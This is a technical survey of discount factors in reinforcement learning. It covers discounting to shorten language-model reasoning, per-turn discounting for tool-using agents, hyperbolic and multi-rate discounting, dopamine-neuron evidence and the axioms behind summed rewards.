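With γ below 1, a correct answer is worth less the later it arrives. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, used this to make models reason more briefly. Let p be the model's success rate and let τ be the number of tokens in an answer. A correct answer is worth γ^(τ−1) and a wrong one is worth 0, so the expected discounted return is

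J = p E( γ^(τ−1) | correct )

When 1−γ is small compared with 1/τ, γ^(τ−1) is close to 1 − (1−γ)(τ−1). Averaging over the correct answers, whose mean length is L, gives

J ≈ p( 1 − (1−γ)(L−1) )

Ayoub and colleagues bound the error of this approximation by ½(H−1)(H−2)(1−γ)², where H is the length limit.

Suppose one policy answers correctly 80 per cent of the time in 1,000 tokens and another 78 per cent of the time in 500. The longer, more accurate policy has the higher return only if

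0.80( 1 − 999(1−γ) ) > 0.78( 1 − 499(1−γ) )

which requires 1−γ to be below about 0.00005. The effective horizon must therefore be at least 20,000 tokens, twenty times the length of the longer answer. If both answers were ten times as long, 1−γ would have to be below about 0.000005. At γ = 0.999, the shorter policy wins easily, with a return of about 0.47 against 0.29.

Only correct answers count towards L, so the discounted return doesn't depend on the length of wrong answers. Discounting therefore differs from a small penalty per token when some answers are wrong, although Ayoub and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. The penalty applies to wrong answers too, so a model can raise its score by giving up early on questions it can't solve, whereas it gains nothing by doing so under discounting.

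As γ approaches 1, the success rate dominates J and length only breaks ties. Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell optimal policy, one that stays optimal for every γ close enough to 1, has the highest success rate available and, among policies with that rate, the shortest correct answers. They conclude that training can shorten answers up to a certain point without losing accuracy. But the theorem doesn't establish that models write more than they need, which has to be tested by experiment. If every extra hundred tokens made the model slightly more accurate, the Blackwell optimal policy would write the long answers.

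### Results on mathematics questions

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without discounting. They scored each answer as

γᴷ × (reward for correctness) + (reward for format)

where K is the number of tokens in the reasoning, which the model puts between special tags. They left the final answer out of K because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes dropped the tags that the checking program needed, or shortened long numbers by leaving off zeros.

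They also penalised large departures from a recent copy of the model. They warn that without this penalty, a model trained to be brief can collapse, learning to stop early and losing its ability to reason.

GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which makes the pressure to be brief stronger than the formula for J suggests. Suppose all four answers to a question are correct, two with 100 tokens of reasoning and two with 200, and γ = 0.9999. Their scores are about 0.99 and 0.98, so the credits are about +0.005 and −0.005 before the division and +1 and −1 after it. The gap is then as large as the one between correct and wrong answers in a mixed group. On questions the model always gets right, moving γ closer to 1 therefore barely weakens the pressure. Once brevity causes mistakes, the groups contain wrong answers again, and correctness mostly determines the credits.

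| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Mean tokens, γ = 1 | Mean tokens, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
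| Qwen2.5 14B, AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

On GSM8K and MATH, accuracy hardly changed and answers became 13 to 22 per cent shorter. These results average three training runs per setting, with ten evaluations of each. The equal accuracy is partly due to selection, because Ayoub and colleagues picked the discount factor that gave the shortest answers among those that matched undiscounted accuracy in training. A suitable γ existed for each model, but a designer has to search for it.

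Results on the harder tests were mixed. With discounting, two larger models, Phi-4 and Qwen2.5 14B, wrote answers 14 to 43 per cent shorter on four sets of competition and science problems. Both models' accuracy rose on three of the sets, sometimes by very little, and fell slightly on OLYMPIAD. The theory does not explain a rise in accuracy, because training at γ = 1 already optimises accuracy alone. The gain on AIME 2025 was fewer than two extra problems out of 30. To give both versions similar numbers of tokens in training, Ayoub and colleagues also sometimes had the discounted models write more answers per question, and the extra attempts alone could have raised accuracy.

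Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Stronger discounting (a lower γ) reliably shortened the model's answers but could also make it less accurate. The formula predicts this drop in accuracy when the saving in length outweighs the loss in success.

Most developers who want shorter answers keep γ = 1 and change the reward. Among the methods Yang and colleagues describe, ThinkPrune gives no reward to answers above a length limit and lowers the limit in stages, while DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the answer's length beyond a threshold. Such rules let the designer choose a target length, whereas a discount favors shortening every correct answer, however short it already is. Yang and colleagues consider discounting largely unexplored as a way to control length, and suggest testing whether it adds anything to an explicit penalty.

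### The case that a discount is impractical

Li, Tsu and colleagues (2026), in *Fibration Policy Optimization*, take the opposite view, that training a language model effectively requires γ = 1. They reach it from trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method that PPO simplifies. TRPO guarantees improvement as long as each update stays within a small distance of the old policy. In the version Li and colleagues study, the largest shift in probability at any state can be at most

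(1−γ)/(8γ)

At γ = 0.99, an update can move at most about 0.13 per cent of the probability and keep the guarantee. At γ = 1 the limit is zero, so any update that moves probability loses the guarantee.

A designer might respond by starting γ below 1 and raising it during training. Li and colleagues call this impractical for language models because a discount exponentially shrinks the reward at the end of the answer, which is usually the only information the model gets. They add that changing γ during training also changes the scale of the rewards. They don't test either point with an experiment. Their own method keeps γ = 1 and replaces TRPO's limit with one set by hand.

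The two papers conflict over whether discounting must harm learning from a reward that arrives only at the end. Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with such a reward and a γ below 1, and they did about as well as the undiscounted models or better. The size of the exponential shrinking that worries Li and colleagues depends on γ and on how many tokens away the reward is. At γ = 0.9999, a reward 200 tokens away keeps 98 per cent of its value, and one 10,000 tokens away keeps 37 per cent. In GRPO, shrinking all the rewards in a group by the same factor has almost no effect, because the program divides by their spread, so discounting matters only when responses in the group differ in length.

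Other parts of the argument still hold. Ayoub and colleagues compared separate runs at different values of γ, so their results don't show what happens when γ is raised during a run. A discount as mild as the worked example requires would not make TRPO's guarantee practical, because at 1−γ = 0.00005 an update could move only about 0.0006 per cent of the probability. The experiments also used short answers, with averages below 1,300 tokens and a limit of 4,096 at most, so they don't show whether a discount is workable for models that reason for tens of thousands of tokens, where a safe γ may be much closer to 1.

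Answer length affects GRPO's updates even when γ = 1. Li and colleagues note that GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so a token in a 1,000-token answer counts half as much as one in a 500-token answer. This reinforces correct answers more strongly per token when they are short, but it also penalizes wrong answers less per token when they are long, so the net effect can be longer or shorter answers.

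### Discounting per turn

An agent that uses tools works in turns. The model writes a message or command, receives a reply from a user or program, and writes again. The designer can count delay in turns instead of tokens. A discount of 0.9 per turn leaves a reward ten turns away with 35 per cent of its weight. If every turn has 1,000 tokens, this equals about 0.9999 per token.

When turns vary in length, discounting per token and discounting per turn encourage different behavior. With a discount per token, each token of thinking reduces the value of later rewards, but waiting for a command to finish does not. With a discount per turn, each extra exchange reduces that value, however much thinking it contains, so a model can raise its return by packing more text into fewer turns. Discounting per turn makes more sense if the tools are slow or expensive, or if a user has to read and answer each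 message.

Published discounts per turn can be far lower than any that would work per token. Cognition's Kevin-32B (2025), which writes and revises code for graphics processors over several turns, used a discount of 0.4. Each version of the code is scored, and the return for a turn is that version's score plus 40 per cent of the next version's, 16 per cent of the one after that, and so on. The discount here mainly determines how much credit an early draft gets for the improvements it leads to. A discount of 0.4 would be much too low for an agent rewarded only at the end of ten turns, because the first turn would receive about 0.03 per cent of the reward.

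Long interactions also make group credit less accurate. A tool's reply can sharply change the chance of success, for example when it contains exactly the data the model needed, and this moves V(s) far from V(s₀). A critic could track such changes, but Hu and colleagues consider it hard to learn accurate values for every token over several turns.

Their alternative, SeeUPO, needs neither a critic nor a discount. It treats each turn as a single action and updates the turns in reverse order. When it updates an early turn, it has already improved the policy for later turns, so it evaluates the early turn by what the improved policy would do afterward. One would solve the Bellman equation in the same order for a task with a fixed number of steps.

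Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on AppWorld and BFCL v4, two benchmarks of tool use over several turns. With Qwen3 14B, it succeeded in 60.8 per cent of attempts on average, a relative gain of 43 to 55 per cent over the existing algorithms. With Qwen2.5 14B, the relative gain was 24 to 42 per cent. Updating in reverse order also worked better than the other orders they tried. The experiments didn't compare discount factors, so they don't show which γ per turn would work best.

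The proof that SeeUPO reaches the best policy assumes accurate advantages and, in effect, a separate policy for each turn. In practice one network generates every turn, so an update for the last turn can change what the model does in the first. Hu and colleagues argue that a large network has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns.

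## One exponential rate, or several

A constant γ reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction for each unit of delay, whether designers count delay in steps, tokens or turns. People and animals often don't discount this way, and some researchers have built agents that use other discount curves or several rates at once. The main difficulty with other curves is that they can make an agent keep changing its plans.

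### Why a constant rate keeps plans stable

Suppose an agent gives a reward n steps away the weight w(n) and uses the same weights at every step. It compares a reward 10 steps away with one 11 steps away using the ratio w(11)/w(10). One step later, the same rewards are 9 and 10 steps away, and the ratio is w(10)/w(9). If the two ratios differ, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards. To rule out all such reversals, w(1)/w(0), w(2)/w(1) and all later ratios must equal the same number, γ.

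Robert Strotz published this result in 1955, and *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) derives it for agents that act in discrete steps. The paper's theorem also covers discount weights that change with the agent's age. Plans stay the same in every environment if and only if the weights at each age are a constant multiple of the original weights on the remaining dates. An agent can therefore plan consistently with almost any discount curve if it assigns the weights to calendar dates at the start and doesn't shift them as time passes.

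For example, an agent that weights the reward at step t by 1/t² is time-consistent. Delaying a reward from step 1 to step 2 reduces its weight by three quarters, but delaying it from step 100 to step 101 reduces its weight by only about 2 per cent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a time-consistent curve whose effective horizon grows in this way.

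Time-inconsistent discounting can leave an agent with no reward at all. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can collect a reward once, at any step, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent that counts only the current step's reward and the next step's, at equal weight, always plans to collect at the next step, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent with γ = 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step.

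An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. Lattimore and Hutter prove that such a game always has an equilibrium, but it may have several. In the payment example, the selves could agree to collect at odd steps or at even steps. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason to prefer consistent discounting. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm. Serious problems, they note, seem rare in game-playing programs that look a fixed number of moves ahead.

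### Hyperbolic discounting from an unknown survival rate

Lattimore and Hutter cite evidence that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+kt), produces such reversals.

With k = 1, a reward of 10 now is worth 10, and a reward of 15 one step later is worth 15/2 = 7.5, so the agent prefers the 10. If both rewards are ten steps further away, the 10 is worth 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 15 is worth 15/12 = 1.25, so the agent prefers the 15. An exponential agent prefers the 15 whenever γ is above 2/3, however far away the two rewards are.

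The hyperbolic curve can come from uncertainty about survival. Suppose the workshop's landlord may close it at any time, at a constant hazard rate λ, so that the chance of still being open after t days is e^(−λt). If the owner knows λ, this is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). If the owner doesn't know λ but thinks low rates more likely than high ones, with probability density (1/k)e^(−λ/k), the chance of survival is the average of the exponential curves:

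∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) ∫ e^(−λ(1/k + t)) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1+kt)

where the integrals run from 0 to infinity. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, take this derivation from a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou. Other beliefs about λ give other curves. If the owner thinks every rate between 0 and k equally likely, for instance, the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

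The curve flattens because a workshop that has lasted a long time probably has a lenient landlord. After t days of survival, the owner's expected hazard rate falls from k to k/(1+kt), so an owner who learns from survival won't reverse the earlier choice. On day 10, with k = 1, the chance of surviving one more day is (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, so the 15 is worth 13.75 and still beats the 10. An unknown hazard rate therefore justifies the hyperbolic curve, but not restarting it each day. Restarting would make sense only if the hazard rate were drawn again, for example because a new landlord had taken over.

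### A network with many discount factors

A hyperbolic value doesn't obey the ordinary Bellman equation, because the weights don't shrink by a constant factor. Fedus and colleagues get around this with the identity

∫ γ^(kt) dγ = 1/(1+kt)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic value of a policy is therefore an average of its exponential values over many discount factors, each of which does obey a Bellman equation. Their network has shared lower layers and a separate output for each of a limited number of discount factors. To choose an action, the agent takes a weighted sum of these outputs as an approximation to the integral.

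The first test was a choice between paths, where path i has i² steps and ends in a reward of i. Training had no hazard, but in the test each episode had its own hidden hazard rate, drawn from the distribution above with k = 0.05. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor tried, γ = 0.975. The agent with γ = 0.975 still picked the right path despite its larger error. The hyperbolic agent's accuracy also depended on a good guess at k. When it assumed k = 0.025, its error rose to 0.814, worse than the best exponential agent's.

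Fedus and colleagues added hyperbolic discounting to Rainbow, a strong variant of deep Q-learning, and tested it on 19 randomly chosen Atari games, with three runs per game. The hyperbolic agent did better than the original Rainbow on 14 of them. They then trained a version that learned all the same values but chose its actions using a single γ. It did almost as well as the hyperbolic agent, and the difference was not significant.

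Fedus and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to the extra predictions, which act as an auxiliary task and help the shared layers learn useful features. They weren't surprised that the hyperbolic curve itself added little, since Atari games have little of the uncertain hazard that would favour it. But on a subset of ten games, the extra predictions worked badly with prioritised replay, a technique that trains more often on surprising experiences.

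### Resetting the clock

Fedus and colleagues' agent uses the same weights on its discount factors at every step. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) object that this restarts the hyperbolic curve each time the agent acts, so its policy may not be optimal for any single objective. They credit the point to a 2022 paper by Schultheis and co-workers.

An agent that discounts rewards using an equally weighted average of two exponential curves, with factors 0.2 and 0.9, can abandon its own plan. At the start, a reward of 10 at step 10 is worth about 1.7 and a reward of 15 at step 11 is worth about 2.4, so the best plan is to wait for the 15. At step 10, if the agent still weights the two curves equally, it values the 15 at 15 × (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 8.25 and takes the 10 instead.

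Moghimi and colleagues' remedy is to include the time step in the state and let the weights change. If discount factor γᵢ starts with weight wᵢ, its weight at step t becomes

wᵢγᵢᵗ / Σ wⱼγⱼᵗ

By step 10, almost all the weight in the example is on 0.9, so the reward of 15 is worth about 13.5 and the agent keeps to its plan. If the discount factors are possible survival rates, this formula is the update the workshop's owner makes after surviving t days.

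The experiments tested the remedy on 50 Atari games. Agents trained for 10 million steps, with three runs per game. Every agent except the one with a single discount factor learned values for ten discount factors.

| Moghimi and colleagues' agent compared with | Did the other agent see the time step? | Games in which their agent did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent with fixed weights | No | 39 of 50 | 18% |
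| Hyperbolic agent with fixed weights | Yes | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Agent acting on the largest of the ten discount factors | No | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| Agent with one discount factor, 0.99 | No | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The second row is the fairest test of the remedy, and its smaller gain suggests that part of the improvement in the first row came from letting the agent see the time step. The last two rows don't isolate the effect of hyperbolic discounting, because neither exponential agent saw the time step. The scores are also based on the rewards agents collected in the games, with the size of each reward limited, so they don't directly measure how well the agents maximised a hyperbolic return. The changing weights make the agent more far-sighted as an episode goes on, which may help it score well whether or not time consistency matters in itself.

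Moghimi and colleagues also describe their method as capturing human preference reversals. In their investment task, an agent can pay for one goal halfway through and for another, twice as valuable, at the end. With 30 periods, the hyperbolic agent (k = 0.05) bought the early goal in 44 per cent of episodes, compared with 28 per cent for an agent with γ = 0.99. This shows that the hyperbolic agent was less patient, but an exponential agent could behave the same way. The task has rewards on only two dates, so only the ratio of their discount weights matters, and an exponential agent with a γ of about 0.976 would have the same ratio.

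Their agent also commits to the plan that looks best at the start. A person who planned to wait for $110 but then takes the $100 has changed their mind, which the remedy prevents. An agent with fixed weights models that person better, although it is worse at carrying out a plan.

### Splitting, choosing and delaying

Several discount factors can also help an agent pursue an ordinary exponential objective. TD(Δ), which Joshua Romoff and co-workers introduced in 2019, splits a long-horizon value into a short-horizon value plus a series of differences. Write V₁ and V₂ for the values of the same policy at γ₁ and γ₂, where γ₂ is larger, and let W = V₂ − V₁. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other cancels the reward and leaves

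W(s) = E( (γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′) | s )

so the agent can learn W by bootstrapping, with the short-horizon value in place of a reward.

In the workshop under the repair policy, with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.99, W is about 348 in both states. The short-horizon part therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in value between them, and the agent can learn that part before it has learned W. The two parts still add up to the value at γ = 0.99, so splitting the value doesn't change the goal or cause inconsistency.

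Agent57, which Adrià Puigdomènech Badia and co-workers built for Atari games in 2020, trains a family of policies that differ in their discount factor and in the weight of their exploration bonus. At the start of each episode, a separate learning rule picks one policy, favouring those that have recently earned high undiscounted scores. The agent can therefore use a short horizon early in training and a longer one later, or different horizons in different games. It switches policies only between episodes, so a change in γ doesn't make it abandon a plan halfway through.

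Jarboui and Akakzia (2022), in *Delayed Geometric Discounts*, combine discount factors so that rewards some way ahead get the most weight. In the simplest case, with one delay and two equal discount factors, the weight on a reward t steps away is (t+1)γᵗ, which peaks about 100 steps ahead when γ = 0.99. They designed this kind of weighting for tasks where a smaller reward nearby distracts the agent from a larger one further away.

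The best policy for such a curve generally changes over time. Jarboui and Akakzia propose one algorithm that plans a changing policy for a limited number of steps and then switches to ordinary discounting, and another that searches for a good fixed policy. They warn that the second can get stuck in a loop of poor policies.

This can happen when an agent can collect a reward of 1 once, at any step. If its current policy is to collect at once, waiting one step looks better, because the weight rises from 1 to 1.98. If its policy is always to wait, it earns nothing, so collecting now looks better and the next improvement switches the policy back.

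### Dopamine neurons with different rates

Neuroscientists have long compared the activity of dopamine neurons to the one-step error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), usually with a single γ. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) tested whether dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors.

Researchers trained eight mice to associate four odours with water that arrived 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later. They recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain, and analysed the 50 that met their criteria for a usable response. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour that signalled the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew.

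An exponential curve fitted the individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. At 0.56, a reward loses half its weight in about 1.2 seconds. The time is about 0.7 seconds at one standard deviation below the mean (0.35) and about 2.7 seconds at one above (0.77).

A population with several rates can separate the size of a reward from its timing, which a single rate can't do. At a discount factor of 0.5 per second, a reward of 2 in one second and a reward of 4 in two seconds are both worth 1. At 0.8 they are worth 1.6 and 2.56. Dividing the value at 0.8 by the value at 0.5 gives 1.6 for a delay of one second and 1.6² for two seconds, whatever the size of the reward. With enough different rates and little noise, the same principle recovers the expected reward at every future moment.

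Masset and colleagues estimated the discount factors from half of the recorded trials and used them to decode the reward's timing from the neurons' responses in the other half. The decoded times closely matched the real delays. The method beat a model with a single discount factor at the three longer delays, but not at 0.6 seconds.

A second experiment recorded 90 neurons in 13 mice as a virtual corridor moved past them towards a reward. Activity rose steadily in some neurons, fell in others, and changed direction in the rest. Different discount factors can explain this variety. If value grows by a quarter each second, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.8 signals no error, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A neuron with a higher discount factor signals a growing positive error as the reward approaches, and one with a lower discount factor signals a growing negative error. When value grows at a changing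 rate, the activity of a neuron with an intermediate discount factor can change direction.

The discount factors fitted in this experiment averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23. For the 43 neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from the two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45. This suggests that the discount factor is partly a lasting property of each neuron, although the correlation is only moderate.

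They propose that animals discount roughly hyperbolically because the brain combines many exponential rates, as the network of Fedus and colleagues does. The recordings aren't a direct test of this, because the mice never had to choose between an earlier and a later reward. The neurons' discount factors also didn't correlate with how the mice licked in anticipation of the water. The results are evidence that dopamine neurons in mice differ in their discount rates, and that their combined activity carries information about when a reward will come. It is still unknown how the rest of the brain uses that information.

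## Adding rewards over time: the axioms and the counterexamples

An agent with one discount rate or several still scores a course of events by adding up weighted rewards. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", the reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

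### A utility for whole histories

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of histories, where a history is the full record of what the agent observes and does. Since chance affects what happens, the ranking also has to cover lotteries, which give each history some probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms for such rankings in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
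- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than a coin toss between B and C, and the same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking of lotteries meets all four axioms exactly when it orders them by their average utility, for some utility function u that assigns a number to every history. This function is unique except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as on a temperature scale.

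None of these axioms concerns time. The utility of a week in the workshop could be its total takings, the takings of its best day or those of its worst. Bowling and colleagues point out that any such utility still takes the form of a sum if the reward for a step t after a history h is

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

When the agent adds up these rewards, the intermediate terms cancel and leave the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent might need to remember all of it to compute the reward. The reward hypothesis rules something out only if the reward must depend on the latest step alone, and that requires a fifth axiom.

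### The axiom about time

In a 2019 paper that questioned the constant discount factor, Pitis credits Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic treatment of discounted sums, in 1960. Koopmans's stationarity axiom concerns streams of consumption that involve no chance. If two streams have the same first period, then removing that period and shifting the rest one period earlier must not change which stream is better.

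Pitis's version, dynamic consistency, is time consistency with chance allowed for. When an agent takes action a in state s, its utilities just before and just after the action must rank all plans for what follows, and all lotteries over those plans, in the same way. Two utilities that do so can differ only in their zero point and unit, so

U(before) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E( U(after) )

The shift in the zero point is the reward, and the change of unit is the discount factor.

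Bowling and colleagues reach the same form from an axiom they call temporal γ-indifference. Write tA for a step t followed by the lottery A. In the simplest case, where γ = 1, a coin toss between tA and B must be exactly as good as a coin toss between tB and A. The step t has a probability of one half either way, so the agent doesn't mind which of the two futures it delays. For other values of γ, the axiom changes the odds of the two tosses, so that in terms of average utility

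u(tA) + γu(B) = u(tB) + γu(A)

Moving the terms in A to one side and those in B to the other gives

u(tA) − γu(A) = u(tB) − γu(B)

This holds for every A and B, so the difference depends only on t. Calling it r(t) gives u(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A), and applying the formula to one step after another gives

r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …

The axioms lead to a sum of rewards, but they allow the discount factor γ to depend on what happens at each step. Bowling and colleagues keep γ between 0 and 1. Pitis requires only that the distant future eventually stops mattering, so γ can exceed 1 at some steps. Earlier economists had ruled this out because the utility of an agent that repeated such a step forever could grow without limit. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess player can't keep making the same opening move.

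Pitis uses three parallel paths along a cliff to show why a varying discount factor matters. Walking forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Suppose that jumping from the middle path immediately is worth 80, and jumping after one more step is worth 70. With γ fixed at 0.9, the reward for a step along the middle path must then be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, which makes staying there forever worth −20. Suppose that heading down from the high path immediately is worth 70, and heading down after one more step is worth 60. The reward for a step along the high path is then −3, and staying there forever is worth −30.

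The high path should be worth 50 more than the middle one but comes out 10 lower. With these numbers, it comes out lower at every constant γ below 1. Letting the factor vary removes the conflict. All the values fit if the middle path has a factor of 0.875 and a reward of 0, and the high path has a factor of 0.5 and a reward of 25.

### Goals that depend on the best result

Some goals violate the axiom about time even if the discount factor can vary. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of drug discovery, where the agent only has to find the best molecule. Suppose one search finds molecules that score 6 and 6, and another finds molecules that score 9 and 0. An agent that adds up the scores prefers the first search, by 12 to 9, but a chemist who will develop only the best molecule prefers the second, because its best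 molecule scores 9 instead of 6.

After a score of 9, the chemist doesn't care whether the next molecule scores 0 or 6, but would prefer a 10. If the chemist's utility had the form r + γu(rest), that indifference would require γ to be 0, and then a 10 couldn't matter either.

The designer can still use a sum of rewards by rewarding only improvements on the best score so far. The scores 6 and 6 then earn 6 + 0 = 6, and 9 and 0 earn 9 + 0 = 9, as the chemist wants. This is the history-dependent reward of Bowling and colleagues, except that it needs only the best score so far instead of the whole history. The state has to include that score, so if scores are whole numbers from 0 to 100, there can be up to 101 times as many states.

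This repair can fail under discounting. At γ = 0.8, a search that finds molecules scoring 6 and then 8 earns 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.6, while one that finds 0 and then 9 earns only 7.2, although its best molecule is better. *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes the same problem in training an agent to edit topological summaries of data, and suggests giving a single reward at the end. It also suggests potential-based shaping, which adds intermediate rewards in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. For the chemist, such a reward is γm′ − m, where m is the best score before the step and m′ the best after it. Over T steps, the discounted rewards add up to γᵀ times the final best score, so they rank searches of equal length correctly.

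### Attitudes to risk

The same repair works for a designer who dislikes risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers a choice between a certain reward of 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher average, but many people would take the 5. Economists usually model this with a concave utility, one that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. Under the square root, the certain 5 has a utility of about 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of about 1.66.

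With a square-root utility, the right choice depends on past earnings. An agent that has already earned 100 should take the gamble, because its expected utility is about 10.27, compared with 10.25 for the certain 5. The original state doesn't include past earnings, but the designer can add the running total g to it and replace each reward r with √(g + r) − √g. Without discounting, these new rewards add up to the square root of the final total.

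Skalse and Abate prove that this can't be done without enlarging the state. If two reward functions on the same states and actions, with the same constant γ of at least 0.5, rank every conceivable history the same way, their returns differ only in zero point and unit, so neither return can be a strictly concave function of the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the agent can reach each state in only one way. Each state then identifies its own past, and adding a running total to the state partly achieves the same thing. They object that writing such a reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, but a designer doesn't need that knowledge to keep a running total.

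Their theorem also depends on the constant γ. Suppose the workshop's owner values an undiscounted total G at 1 − e^(−0.1G), a standard concave utility. For a day that earns x, followed by later days with utility u, the utility is

(1 − e^(−0.1x)) + e^(−0.1x) u

which is a reward plus a discounted remainder. Running the machine, which earns 6, gives a reward of 0.45 and a discount factor of 0.55. Repairing it, which costs 1, gives a reward of about −0.11 and a discount factor of about 1.11. This owner's aversion to risk therefore fits the axioms without a running total, as long as the discount factor can vary and can exceed 1, as Pitis allows.

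A penalty on variance is harder to accommodate. An agent that scores a lottery by its average return minus its variance prefers a guaranteed return of 5 to a guaranteed return of 4. But its preference reverses if it gets the return only when a fair coin lands heads, and 0 otherwise. The toss for 5 has an average of 2.5 and a variance of 6.25, so it scores −3.75. The toss for 4 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. This reversal violates the independence axiom. It also means the agent rejects the toss for 5 even though its return is at least as high as the other's whichever way the coin lands. No utility function over histories gives this ranking, however much of the past the state records.

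Variance depends on the square of the average return, and a single history doesn't determine the average. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove that some objectives that apply a function to the average return match no utility function over histories. They give the example of a designer who wants a course of events to have at least a certain probability but doesn't care how far the probability exceeds that minimum.

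Bowling and colleagues instead attribute the problem with a variance penalty to the axiom about time, and write that adding information to the state overcomes it. In their example, the agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. A state that records the first reward makes this policy possible, and a reward for reaching a total of exactly 1 makes it optimal. But the other policies rank differently under that reward than under the variance penalty, and the designer has to work out the best policy before writing the reward.

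### Several objectives

Designers often want several things at once, such as a taxi that is safe, punctual and economical. Skalse and Abate ask when a single reward can replace several. They require it to rank all policies correctly, because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy and the reward has to guide them among the others. They prove that a single reward can do this only if the designer's ranking matches some fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Most other rules fail:

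| Rule for combining objectives | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|
| Maximise the most important objective and use the next only to break ties | When at most one ranking is really in play, because the objectives are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites |
| Maximise whichever objective is doing worst | When the same objective is lowest under every policy |
| Meet as many minimum levels as possible | When no minimum level separates one policy from another |
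| Maximise one objective subject to a minimum level of another | When the objectives rank policies alike, or the minimum never separates policies |

The goal of maximising the worst-scoring objective can't be captured by a single reward. Suppose one policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, and another scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between them gives an average of 5 for each objective, so the lowest score rises from 0 to 5. With a single reward, the coin toss would score halfway between the two policies on average, so it could never beat both.

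Minimum levels also break the independence axiom, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. Suppose the taxi must keep its average energy balance at 0 or above. Route A earns 1 with a balance of 0, and route B earns 3 with a balance of −1, so A is better because B breaks the rule. Now suppose the taxi takes A or B only half the time, and otherwise takes route C, which earns 0 with a balance of 1. Both mixtures satisfy the rule, but the one with B earns 1.5 on average and the one with A only 0.5, so the mixture with B is better.

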